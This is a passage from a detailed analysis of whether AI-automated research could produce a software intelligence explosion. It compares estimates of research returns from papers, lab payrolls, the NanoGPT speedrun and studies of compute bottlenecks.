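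Forethought also checked whether the result depends on its exchange rate between capability and numbers, by counting only improvements that make AI systems cheaper to run. Forethought lowers the computer vision estimate from 1.4 to about 1, because a fourfold gain in training efficiency makes the finished model between two and four times cheaper to run. It then raises the estimate to between 1 and 2 to include other savings, such as storing the model's weights with less precision, and concludes that the return is still fairly likely to exceed 1. But this calculation omits the three downward adjustments, even though experiment compute and the scale of hardware would be just as fixed as in the main estimate. Applying them would reduce the range to between 0.3 and 0.6.

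## Estimates from frontier lab data

A few analysts have estimated the return for language models directly rather than by analogy with chess or image recognition. Their central estimates run from just under 1 to 1.9. Most of the spread comes from how they measure research effort. Almost all of them use the simple ratio g_A/g_R or something close to it, so a boom distorts their results too.

### Papers and payrolls

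In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an article for Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated the return to research using two measures of effort. The estimate was well above 1 with one measure and slightly below 1 with the other.

They first repeated the Bayesian calculation of Erdil and colleagues for language models, estimating the growth of effort from publications that OpenAlex labels as both natural language processing and deep learning. The central estimate, as listed by Tadepalli, is 1.89, with a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21. Of their three fields, only language models have an interval entirely above 1. For computer vision they found 1.26 (0.73 to 2.09), and for reinforcement learning Chan and colleagues report an interval of 0.38 to 2.71. Erdil and colleagues had estimated 1.44 for computer vision by much the same method, so repeating the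 calculation can change these medians by more than 10%.

The interval for language models does not include uncertainty about which publications to count, which may matter more than the uncertainty it does include. The count leaves out computer vision researchers, even though language models use residual connections, shortcuts that carry a signal past some of a network's layers, and that idea came largely from computer vision. If the number of vision researchers grew more slowly than the number of language researchers, including them would raise the estimate. But the count also misses people who train models at the labs and never publish. If lab staff grew faster than the number of publications, the true return is lower than 1.89.

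Chan and colleagues base their forecast of a tenfold speed-up within about a year and a half on this work. They average the central estimates for the three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With those exponents, each doubling of software takes 76% as long as the last, and if the first takes 4.5 months, the pace is ten times as fast after 17 months. A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Halving both exponents leaves the return at 1.39, but the tenfold speed-up then takes 32 months.

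For their second estimate, Ho and Whitfill turned to OpenAI and the years from November 2022, when it released ChatGPT, to 2025. They used four inputs:

- OpenAI's compute grew at a rate of 1.3, or 3.7-fold a year, according to data on its annual compute spending.
- Its staff grew at a rate of 0.85, or 2.3-fold a year.
- Compute gets a weight of 0.67 in research effort, the midpoint of a guess that it takes 59% to 75% of research spending.
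- Software efficiency grew at a rate of 1.1, the usual threefold a year.

Effort therefore grew at 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15, so the return is 1.1 / 1.15, or 0.96. The guess about the compute weight has little effect on the return, which is 0.99 at the low end of the weight's range and 0.93 at the high end.

The growth rate of compute is a bigger concern because it may measure spending rather than the quantity of compute, which would leave out the falling price of computing. If the price fell 30% a year, the quantity of compute would have grown at a rate of 1.66 and the return would be 0.79.

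Ho and Whitfill estimate a return of 1.89 from publications and 0.96 from OpenAI. If both calculations used an efficiency growth rate of 1.1, a return of 1.89 corresponds to effort growing by about 80% a year, whereas OpenAI's effort more than tripled. They think academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at the labs. If so, a measure of effort that included academic work would grow at a rate between those two, and the return would fall between the two estimates. They don't treat either estimate as reliable. They also divide all their estimates of r by three for a scenario in which experiment compute stops growing, which puts them all below 1.

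### How little it takes to cross the threshold

The OpenAI estimate is exact only if the pace of progress was constant, and Ho and Whitfill say the evidence for this is weak. They mention that reasoning models may have accelerated progress.

If the pace of progress rises by 10% a year and β = 0.5, the correction adds 0.10 / (0.5 × 1.15) = 0.17 to the ratio, which raises the return from 0.96 to 1.13. With the much higher β of 1.01 that Chan and colleagues use, the correction is only 0.09, but that still raises the return above 1. If the pace instead falls by 10% a year, the return drops to 0.78 with β = 0.5.

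With β = 0.5, the return is exactly 1 if the pace of software progress rises by 2.6% a year, for example if software efficiency triples in one year and grows 3.09-fold in the next. No existing measurement of AI software could detect such a small change, so the OpenAI figures cannot show whether the return is above or below 1.

The sample period is also a problem. Tadepalli notes that staff numbers at frontier labs have grown rapidly since ChatGPT came out, so the period probably begins near the start of a boom and lasts about three years. With a λ of 0.3, half of the adjustment takes about two years, so a lab would have been adjusting throughout the period.

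The numerator also mostly reflects progress from before ChatGPT. If effort suddenly started growing faster in late 2022, the ratio is too low for the same reason that the imaginary lab's ratio was too low at the start of its boom.

### Compute belongs in the denominator

An online exchange between forecasters shows how easily this kind of estimate can go wrong. One forecaster, an AI safety researcher, asked whether doubling the labour behind AI research would more than double the gain in efficiency. He assumed that efficiency grew 3.5-fold a year, compute fourfold and effective labour 1.6-fold. He gave compute a weight of 0.4 because he guessed that researchers with a tenth of their compute would work 2.5 times more slowly, and the base-10 logarithm of 2.5 is about 0.4.

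He then treated a year's gain as a constant multiplied by the year's growth in inputs:

3.5 = a × 4^0.4 × 1.6^0.6

This gives a = 1.52. Doubling labour alone would then improve efficiency by a factor of 1.52 × 2^0.6, or 2.3. Since 2.3 is more than 2, he took it as support for an explosion. He also reported a figure of 1.56, below the threshold, for the case where researchers with a tenth of the compute would work three times more slowly. (The formula as he wrote it gives 2.0 in that case.)

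A reader pointed out that the constant depends on the length of the period, even when the underlying trends are the same. Over six months, efficiency grows by a factor of 1.87 and inputs by a factor of 1.52, and the test gives 1.87, which is below 2. Over two years, the test gives 3.5.

Growth rates do not have this problem, because their ratio is the same over any period. The reader therefore divided the growth rate of efficiency by the weighted growth of both inputs:

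r = ln 3.5 / (0.4 × ln 4 + 0.6 × ln 1.6) = 1.25 / 0.84 = 1.5

Compute has to be in the denominator because it helped produce the gains in the numerator. Dividing by labour growth alone would give 2.7, but this would attribute to labour the gains that extra chips made possible. The researcher agreed that his original method was wrong. With compute held fixed, the corrected figure falls to 0.9, although he thought better AI systems might add more to research than this allows for.

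The corrected 1.5 is still far above the 0.96 from OpenAI's figures because the exchange uses different inputs from Ho and Whitfill. When their inputs are changed to those of the exchange one at a time, lowering the weight of compute from 0.67 to 0.4 raises the ratio from 0.96 to 1.07. Slower growth in labour then raises it to 1.37, slightly faster growth in compute lowers it to 1.31, and faster growth in efficiency raises it to 1.50.

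The largest step concerns labour. The researcher believed that the number of staff working on language models had roughly tripled each year but that their average quality had fallen, so he counted labour as doubling each year. He then reduced this to 1.6-fold because people working in parallel duplicate each other's efforts. λ in Jones's equation already accounts for that duplication, so an estimate of λ/β should omit the second discount. Without it, the ratio is 1.3.

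### Efficiency and automation as separate returns

Tadepalli measures both parts of the ratio differently. He measures effort by headcount alone. OpenAI's staff grew at a rate of 0.85 and total headcount at AI labs at about 0.88, and he settles on 0.86. He prefers to measure efficiency by how much less compute a finished model needs for the same task.

His main figure comes from the falling prices at which open models reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. After subtracting the effect of cheaper hardware, this efficiency grew 3.2-fold a year, a log growth rate of 1.17. Since the figure rests on a few models over a short period, Tadepalli pools it with three estimates of training efficiency and gets a rate of 0.92, or 2.5-fold a year. The return is then 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. The GPQA figure alone would give 1.36.

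Tadepalli leaves compute out of the denominator, which the reader in the online exchange warned against. With Ho and Whitfill's compute growth and weight, the ratio would be 0.80. Tadepalli states that his model does not cover the possibility that experiment compute limits research, but the omission moves his central estimate across the threshold.

| Estimate | Efficiency growth | Compute growth | Labour growth | Weight of compute | Ratio |
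|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill, OpenAI | 1.10 | 1.30 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Online exchange, corrected | 1.25 | 1.39 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 1.50 |
| Tadepalli | 0.92 | – | 0.86 | 0 | 1.07 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | any | 1.00 |

Tadepalli's second return, for the range of research tasks that AI can do, also has to exceed 1. Nobody has a list of those tasks, so he infers the rate of automation from METR's time horizons. These have doubled every 131 days since 2023, a continuous growth rate of 1.93 per year, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software. The rate of automation also depends on how much research work consists of long tasks. Using the 96 tasks in METR's test suite with known completion times for skilled people, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before.

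His final input is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which he sets at 0.61. The lower it is, the more the remaining human tasks limit overall progress. Together with staff growth of 0.86, these inputs give a return of about 3.5, with an interval of 0.6 to 8.2. Even if tasks could not substitute for each other at all, the other central values would still give a return of 1.35.

This second return looks comfortable, but I would not trust its distance from the threshold.

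METR assembled its tasks to test AI systems. Very long tasks are presumably expensive to build and time, so real research may contain many more of them than METR's sample does. Using the bottom of Tadepalli's range for this input lowers the return to 1.4. But the apparent acceleration in time horizons suggests that the simple ratio is too low here.

Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from his ranges, and both returns were above 1 in 49% of them. He warns that this share is not a probability. The return for efficiency was the lower of the two in 80% of the draws, and the outcome depended largely on how fast efficiency grew. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

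### The strength of the feedback loop today

An r above 1 makes progress accelerate once AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop already sustains itself while AI does only part of it. Their condition multiplies three quantities around the loop:

r × (proportional rise in research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points per unit of ln A) > 1

Better software makes models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more effort improves the software. Under full automation with R = c · A, effort rises in proportion to efficiency, so the last two quantities multiply to 1 and the condition reduces to r > 1.

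They use their own estimate of r, which is 1. This estimate doesn't depend on how the inputs are weighted, because staff and experiment compute both triple each year in their calibration.

The third quantity, 6.5, is the slope of a line fitted to Epoch AI's data on models' ECI scores against the logarithm of their training compute. At this slope, doubling compute adds about 4.5 points. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling software efficiency has the same effect. This assumption fails if some algorithms help only in large training runs.

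With these two numbers, a 1% gain in efficiency raises a model's ECI score by 0.065 points. For the loop to sustain itself at r = 1, those 0.065 points must raise research effort by 1%, so one full point must raise it by about 15% (1 / 6.5 ≈ 0.15). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

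No one has measured this directly, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it roughly from the past two years. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 together with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. At that time there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster, and one influential study found that it slowed them down. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the system card for another model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that its engineers put their gain from using Claude at about fourfold. Spreading that gain evenly over the 16 points gives ln 4 / 16 = 0.087, or about 9% per point. Multiplying the three quantities gives 1 × 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56, a little over half of what the loop requires.

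Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. It is self-reported, and a METR survey of technical workers in early 2026 found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would be 4% per point. The fourfold figure also covers only engineers' productivity, whereas research effort includes experiment compute. If labour has a weight of 0.33, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation, making every researcher four times as productive raises effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3% per point. To reach 15% per point, AI would have had to raise total research effort almost twelvefold over the 16 points.

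Their own formula for AI labour also suggests that 9% is too high. In it, the rise in effort per point is γ, the exponent that converts capability into numbers of AI workers, times the share of research spending that goes to running AI systems. With γ between 0.15 and 0.3, a 9% rise would require that share to be 29% to 58%, and a 15% rise would require at least 51%. Cunningham and colleagues think the actual share is still low compared with the shares for staff and experiments.

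### What a higher return would change

The conclusion that the loop is too weak depends on r = 1. The table keeps the 9% and the slope of 6.5, assumes that effort triples every year, and varies only the growth of software efficiency.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | r | Rise in effort needed per ECI point | Strength of the loop at 9% per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1× | 0.68 | 23% | 0.38 |
| 3× | 1.00 | 15% | 0.56 |
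| 3.5× | 1.14 | 13% | 0.64 |
| 6× | 1.63 | 9.4% | 0.92 |
| 7× | 1.77 | 8.7% | 1.00 |
| 10× | 2.10 | 7.3% | 1.18 |

The loop would sustain itself at a return of about 1.8, which requires efficiency to grow sevenfold a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues found a sixfold gain, just short of that, while Epoch AI's newsletter gives a tenfold gain. Ho and Whitfill obtained a return of 1.89 from publications, which is also above the threshold.

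But the growth rate of efficiency cannot vary this freely if everything else stays the same. At a slope of 6.5, efficiency that grows sevenfold a year adds 12.6 ECI points a year. With no increase in training compute, that would have produced the 16-point gap between the two Claude models in 15 months, roughly the time between their releases. If training compute did grow, either efficiency grew less than sevenfold a year or the slope is lower than 6.5.

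The slope may well be too high, since newer models tend to have both more compute and better software. Unless the regression controls for release date, the slope includes some of the gains from software. But a lower slope would not make the high estimate any more plausible, because each gain in efficiency would then add fewer points. At a slope of 4 and r = 1, an extra point would have to raise research effort by 25% instead of 15%.

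These checks all suggest the loop was too weak on average to sustain itself between early 2025 and mid-2026. They are much weaker evidence of its strength at the end of that period. If AI's contribution to research was close to nothing at first and grew quickly later, the most recent points added more than the average of 9%. For example, if the gain rose from twofold to fourfold over the last four points, each of those points added 17%, enough to pass the threshold even at r = 1. Cunningham and colleagues expect the amount each point adds to be rising, and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

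Chan and colleagues go further and cite the calibration to support their view that gains from newer systems are "likely approaching that threshold". The calibration contains no separate measurement for newer systems, so their view is a judgement about the trend. In a research note for METR, two of the economists behind the calibration call it "very loose and meant to be a first draft". They regard the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress as the most uncertain part of the loop. A lab could reduce that uncertainty by measuring how much more research its teams complete with a new model than with the previous one.

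## Evidence from an open speed contest and proposed experiments

Most estimates of r use average growth rates, which are reliable only if progress was steady. That assumption is unnecessary with a record of when each improvement came, how large it was and how much work it took. The chess program Stockfish has such a record. For language models, the closest equivalent is the NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest to train a small model as fast as possible.

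The contestants share one program, which trains a model with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on eight Nvidia H100 chips until its prediction error on a fixed sample of web text falls to 3.28. Anyone can submit a change. If it beats the record time, the changed program becomes everyone's new starting point. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 38 contributors set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to less than a minute and a half, a 33-fold speed-up. Most of the improvements were small. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists sixteen changes that each saved between half a second and four seconds.

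Progress slowed sharply during the contest. Training became about 14 times as fast in the first eight months, a yearly growth rate of 4.0, but only a further 2.3 times as fast in the next fifteen months, a rate of 0.7. The average rate for the whole contest is 1.8, so it is a poor guide to either period.

### The price of a 1% gain

*Expenditure horizon* (METR, 2026) estimates the work behind these records in two ways. METR interviewed two prolific contributors, who had spent 142 hours on six records worth 9.8% in total, or about 14 hours per 1%. It also had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, estimate the hours behind each record from the code and discussion. For the six records, the contributors reported 1.58 times as many hours as the model had estimated, so METR multiplied all the model's estimates by 1.58. This gives about 1,650 hours for the whole contest and about 16 hours per 1% since January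 2025. At an assumed wage of $150 an hour, a 1% gain costs roughly $2,500.

We can learn about β from how the effort needed for a 1% gain changes as efficiency improves. In Jones's equation with λ = 1, this effort is proportional to A^β, so each doubling of efficiency multiplies it by 2^β. The effort stays the same if β is 0, rises by 41% if β is 0.5, and doubles if β is 1. A β of 1 puts the return exactly at the threshold of 1.

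METR found no clear rise in the price of a 1% gain while the training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. Taken literally, this result means β is about 0 and the return is infinite, because a team of constant size could keep improving the program exponentially and indefinitely. METR doubts that the price would stay flat over a wider range, and the earlier records support that doubt, since a 1% gain cost only about $200 before January 2025. By METR's figures, the first 14-fold speed-up took about $50,000 of work and the full 33-fold speed-up about $250,000. Fitting the cumulative form of Jones's equation to both points, again with λ = 1, gives a β of 1.9 and a return of 0.5, so the estimated return depends heavily on the starting date.

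I would trust neither figure. The early gains took little work because contributors mostly imported methods that other people had developed. In an April note on the first 77 records, METR (2026) traced only one of the first 20 to an idea from the contest itself. That idea was Muon, a method for updating a model's weights that developers later used in far larger models, such as Kimi K2. A third of the later records were original. METR estimates that an imported change took about two hours of work per 1% gain, and an original one about eight times as much. Counting the outside researchers' work would increase the total work behind the early gains and lower the estimate of β.

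The finding that the hours of work per 1% improvement have stayed flat since 2025 also has weaknesses. The six records in the interviews took anywhere from 4 to 53 hours per 1%, a range too wide to reveal a doubling. The contributors also said that most of their time went into ideas that failed, and failures leave little trace in the submitted code. If failures became more common as easy ideas ran out, an AI model reading that code would probably miss the increase. METR had warned the model about this, but its estimate for one record was still about 7 hours, when the contributor had spent 40. METR's estimate also leaves out about 500 hours that one contributor reported spending over the year on thinking and talking about ideas, equal to 30% of METR's total.

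### Six AI models on the same task

METR then had six AI models try to speed up the program, starting from record 78, which took 85.6 seconds to train its model. Each AI model could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of running it and its experiments on 32 H100 chips. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR measured them again. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster, and GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster.

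METR summarises such results by the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI model and human researchers achieve the same improvement. With a smaller budget the AI model is the better buy, and with a larger one people are. The horizon was $3,300 for Opus 4.8, equivalent to 22 hours of human work. It depends heavily on the uncertain price of human progress:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
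|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

These figures count all the gains that survived remeasurement, although some would be useless outside the contest. One of GPT-5.5's changes, for example, stopped updating part of the network once the error came within about 0.001 of the target. The contest's maintainer would reject that change as brittle, but praised the same model's faster way of loading data. The maintainer judged that about 60% of the gain from Opus 4.8 and 50% of that from GPT-5.5 would be acceptable.

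Experiments made up 70–90% of the AI models' costs, while the human price covers only labour. The two contributors had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for all their records, so this difference matters less than it seems to. METR thinks its set-up wasted experiments, but doubts that a cheaper one would have raised the maximum speed-up.

### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, offer an explanation for gains that come early and then stop. A robot picks apples faster than a person but reaches only the lower branches. Once it has cleared them, running it again achieves nothing. Their equation gives the share of possible improvements that nobody has found yet:

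remaining = s · e^(−h·x_H − a·x_A) + (1 − s) · e^(−h·x_H)

Here s is the share within the AI's reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and AI, and h and a are the rates at which each finds improvements. (Cunningham and Shetty write λ for the robot's reach, which has nothing to do with the λ in Jones's equation.)

Suppose a program has 100 possible improvements, and an AI model can find 30 of them. Per $1,000 spent, people find improvements at a rate of 2% of all those remaining, and the AI model finds them at a rate of 20% of the remaining ones it can find.

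| Improvements found after spending | $5,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 | $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 19 | 26 | 29 | 30 |
| People alone | 10 | 18 | 33 | 63 |

The AI would find 29 improvements for $20,000, whereas extrapolating from its first $5,000 would predict 76. Working alone, it can find at most 30 improvements, which people could find for $17,800, so it can never do more than $17,800 worth of human work, whatever its budget. The best plan is to spend the first $6,750 on the AI and everything after that on people. The AI finds 22 improvements that would have cost $12,600 in human labour, and people then again find 2% of the remaining improvements for each $1,000.

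A new AI model therefore brings a jump in efficiency, followed by a return to the old rate of return. An analyst who measured g_A during the jump and treated it as the lasting rate would overestimate r. The difficulty of the next improvement depends only on A in Jones's equation, but in the apple-picking model it also depends on who made the earlier improvements, because AI has fewer easy gains left in software that AI has already improved. METR's starting point already included some AI-made improvements, which may have shortened the horizons it measured.

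The stall ends when a model with a longer reach arrives. If each generation's discoveries extend the next generation's reach by more than the previous increase, progress can accelerate without people. Cunningham and Shetty expect overall progress to look smooth in practice, partly because labs release models often and partly because human discoveries create new opportunities for AI.

Later tests suggest that newer models stall less abruptly. Prime Intellect, a company that sells computing power, ran 18 models on a version of the contest in which the goal is to use fewer training steps. The step counts in Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* imply that Claude Fable 5 closed 41% of the gap to the human record in its first day and another 41% over the following week or so. It slowed to about an eighth of its first-day pace but did not stop improving. Opus 4.8 slowed much less, keeping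 about three quarters of its first-day pace over the next two days. Neither model reached the human record, so these runs cannot show how far AI would get beyond it. In an earlier trial, described in Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), Opus 4.7 beat the best human result at the time, with 2,930 steps against 2,990. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had carried out about 10,000 training runs between them.

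### From a small contest to a frontier lab

A speedrun attempt takes less than two minutes, so contributors can test an idea many times for a few dollars. One contributor told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute". At a frontier lab, confirming a new pretraining method may take millions of dollars of compute. Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, reports that the improvements that help most at large scale also need the most compute to find and validate. If so, the contest leaves out the research for which a shortage of chips matters most. Some ideas, such as Muon, do transfer to large models, but small adjustments to a schedule or a learning rate may not.

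The fixed target is another limitation, because the contest measures how quickly a program reaches an old level of performance, whereas labs also look for methods that produce new capabilities. The contest covers only pretraining, and contributors can tune their changes to one error threshold on one type of machine. The list of records also omits everyone who tried and failed. METR is somewhat reassured that ten people account for 90% of the speed-up, which makes a large unseen group of contributors less likely.

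Public records help human contributors, but they make tests of AI less reliable. In trial runs from record 12, Opus 4.7 openly applied improvements it recalled from later records, and METR excluded those runs from its results. METR's checks found no knowledge of anything after record 78 in any model. But the contest has become a standard test, because *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) turned its history into 19 tasks for AI agents. Developers may have trained their models on it, and OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed whether they did.

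METR also tested AI working alone, while researchers normally use it as an assistant. The horizons are therefore very little evidence of how much AI speeds up human researchers, as The Decoder points out in *METR introduces a new metric*. METR would like an experiment comparing people with and without AI help, but considers it hard to organise.

### Experiments and data from the labs

Better contest records would be a cheap start. If contributors logged their hours as they worked, including the hours spent on failures, analysts could estimate β for this task without guessing effort from code. Research at the labs needs other evidence, and the main proposals differ greatly in cost:

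| Proposal | Unknown it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Give teams random amounts of staff and compute | Substitution, and λ within a team | Months of researchers' time, plus chips |
| Do the same with AI labour | Substitution between AI labour and compute | Running the models, plus chips |
| Ask managers about doubled staff or compute | Rough values for λ and substitution | A few hours of their time |
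| Test new algorithms at several scales | The part of g_A that does not depend on growing compute | About a fifth of a frontier training run per algorithm |
| Combine old and new data with old and new methods | The part of g_A due to data | Many small training runs |
| Publish dated figures on compute, staff and spending | g_A and g_R, and possibly λ and β | Little money, but some loss of secrecy |

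In their article for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill suggested randomising compute budgets, and Cunningham and colleagues proposed varying staff as well. If giving a team ten times the staff but the same chips barely speeds up its progress, compute is a bottleneck. Giving teams more of both would provide an estimate of λ, but it would only account for duplication within a team, because two teams that unknowingly ran the same experiment would each seem fully productive. Replacing people with AI agents makes the experiment cheaper and the labour easy to count, but the agents may stall where people would not, so the results might not apply to human researchers.

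Cunningham and colleagues propose surveying managers on how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling both makes progress 1.5 times as fast, λ is log₂ 1.5, or about 0.6. The question must be about the immediate pace of progress, because the long-run effect on efficiency also depends on β.

The answers would be much less useful for estimating the elasticity of substitution between staff and compute. Suppose that λ is 0.6 and that staff and compute start with equal weight. Doubling staff alone speeds up progress by 23% if the elasticity is 1 and by 19% if it is 0.5, a difference no manager could detect. Increasing staff tenfold would speed up progress by 100% and 43%, respectively. A question about a tenfold increase would therefore be more informative, although managers have less experience to base an answer on.

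Some past gains appeared only in large training runs, so scaling tests would help to show how much progress would continue on a fixed stock of chips. A lab could train models with and without a new method at a thousandth, a hundredth and a tenth of the compute of a frontier run. Those six runs would together use 22% of the compute of one frontier run. They would show whether the method's saving grows with scale, but only a full-size run, which few organisations can afford, would show whether the trend continues through the last factor of ten.

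Researchers could isolate the effect of data by training four versions of a model, one for each combination of old or new method and old or new data. Suppose the old method needs 100 units of compute to reach a given score on old data and 50 on new data, while the new method needs 40 on old data and 20 on new data. Better data then reduces the compute needed by a factor of 2, and better methods reduce it by a factor of 2.5. The experiment is fairly cheap to run for pretraining, where small models and public datasets are available, but only the labs have the data to run it for post-training.

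Cunningham and colleagues ask labs for the training compute of recent models, which would improve estimates of g_A. They also ask for data relevant to g_R: spending on experiments and on AI labour over time, broken down by research area, and total research spending, with a price index that each lab constructs for its own inputs. They also suggest a randomised trial of how much a more capable model adds to researchers' productivity, which would measure the strength of today's feedback loop rather than r.

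The timing of changes in effort and efficiency matters as much as their size. Twelve quarterly figures for each would be far more useful than a three-year average, and might let researchers estimate λ and β separately, at least roughly. Labs presumably already have most of the effort figures in their accounts.

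## Whether past returns carry over to automated research

Even if the labs published all these figures, and they showed that the return to research from 2022 to 2025 was exactly 1.2, that number could be a poor forecast for automated research. It would describe research done by people, in companies that bought more chips every year and worked on every part of their software. Automated research may differ in each of these respects.

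### More researchers on the same chips

From late 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's compute grew even faster than its staff. In a software intelligence explosion, only the amount of research labour grows. To see what that does to the return, research effort has to be split into its inputs:

R = E^w · L^(1−w)

E is experiment compute, L is cognitive labour by people or AI, and w is the weight of compute. This form, called Cobb-Douglas, assumes that the weights stay the same however scarce one input becomes relative to the other.

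If w is 2/3, doubling both inputs doubles research effort, but doubling labour alone raises it by only 26%. The return to cognitive labour is (1 − w) · r, or a third of r, so the estimate of 0.96 from OpenAI's figures becomes 0.32. At that return, with β = 0.5, each doubling of efficiency would take 27% longer than the last. Progress would accelerate only if r were above 3, and even the estimate of 1.89 from published papers on language models is far below that.

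The result depends on how labour and compute are weighted. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the same form but gives labour a weight of 0.7, because pay makes up about 70% of spending on research and development in general. Forethought gives labour a weight of 0.5. A lower weight for compute also raises r, since compute has grown faster than labour. With OpenAI's growth rates, a compute weight of 0.3 gives an r of 1.12 and a return to cognitive labour of 0.78. The return to cognitive labour exceeds 1 only if compute's weight is below 0.16, but OpenAI's reported spending on salaries and research compute in 2024 implies a weight of 0.59.

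Constant weights are themselves an assumption. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily a lab can replace one input with the other, and Cobb-Douglas sets it to exactly 1. Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when automated research on fixed chips would lead to explosive growth for other values:

| Elasticity of substitution | Relation between labour and compute | Condition for explosive growth |
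|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Substitutes | r > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | Cobb-Douglas | (1 − w) · r > 1 |
| Below 1 | Complements | β < 0 |

If β were below 0, improvements would get easier to find as software improved, and a human team of constant size could produce an explosion without help from AI. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible. So if labour and experiments are complements, the past value of r cannot show that progress would explode, because no amount of labour makes up for a fixed supply of experiments.

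Progress could still speed up a great deal before reaching the limit. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calculates that with an elasticity of about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast. This assumes that labour and compute start with equal weight. If compute starts with a weight of 2/3, the same formula limits progress to less than 8 times as fast.

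The acceleration ends well before that limit. Suppose r is 3, the elasticity is 0.83 and the two inputs start with equal weight. The return to cognitive labour is then 1.5, so progress speeds up. The weight on AI labour falls as that labour becomes abundant, reaching one third after a 32-fold increase. At that point the return to cognitive labour has fallen to 1, and progress slows from then on.

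### What labs' spending shows about substitution

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the choices of four labs, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. They assume that each lab picks the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research it wants to do. If compute becomes half as expensive relative to staff, a lab with σ = 1 doubles its compute per researcher, so its spending is divided as before. With σ = 2 it quadruples its compute per researcher, and with σ = 0 it changes nothing. In general:

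ln(E/L) = constant + σ · ln(p_L/p_E)

Here p_L is the cost of a researcher and p_E is the cost of a unit of compute. A regression of compute per researcher on relative prices gives σ as the slope. Whitfill and Wu let the constant differ between labs.

The equation treats a unit of compute as equally useful in every year. But a lab that trains a model a thousand times larger than before may also need larger experiments, because small ones no longer reveal what works at the new scale. Whitfill and Wu's alternative replaces raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, x · E/T, where T is the compute used for training the lab's models and x allows for experiments smaller than a full training run. If researchers can learn what they need from runs a thousandth of the full size, x is 1,000. The regression then has one more term:

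ln(E/L) = constant + σ · ln(p_L/p_E) + (1 − σ) · ln T

The two versions give opposite answers. With raw compute, σ is 2.58, so labour and compute are easy to substitute. With near-frontier experiments, σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. An elasticity of 0 would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. Whitfill and Wu also calculated wider standard errors that allow for guesswork in the data, 0.66 for the first estimate and 0.42 for the second. Even with these, the first estimate is more than two standard errors above 1 and the second is more than two below it.

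Both versions interpret the growing share of research budgets that labs spent on compute. Chips became much cheaper relative to staff, and if labs spend a larger share of their money on an input as it gets cheaper, the two inputs must be substitutes. But training runs grew so fast that the cost of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than pay. If labs spend a larger share on an input as it gets more expensive, they must be unable to do without it, which makes the inputs complements.

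The data are too limited to show which version is right. They consist of only 27 observations, one per lab per year, and 11 of them come from DeepMind. Reliable figures on pay exist for DeepMind and for OpenAI's early years as a nonprofit, and Whitfill and Wu filled in the rest from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. The research compute series is the weakest, because Whitfill and Wu applied OpenAI's 2024 ratio of research to training compute, one to three, to every lab in every year.

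This assumption is a particular problem for the second version because, if E is always a third of T, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, so the regression cannot measure how labs respond to changes in it. The estimate of −0.10 then depends only on how headcount moved with relative prices, after allowing for training compute. The equation also fits suspiciously well, explaining 98% of the variation, partly because training compute is now on both sides of it. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio of E to T changed a lot.

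They repeated both regressions on different samples and with different methods (standard errors in brackets):

| Sample or method | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
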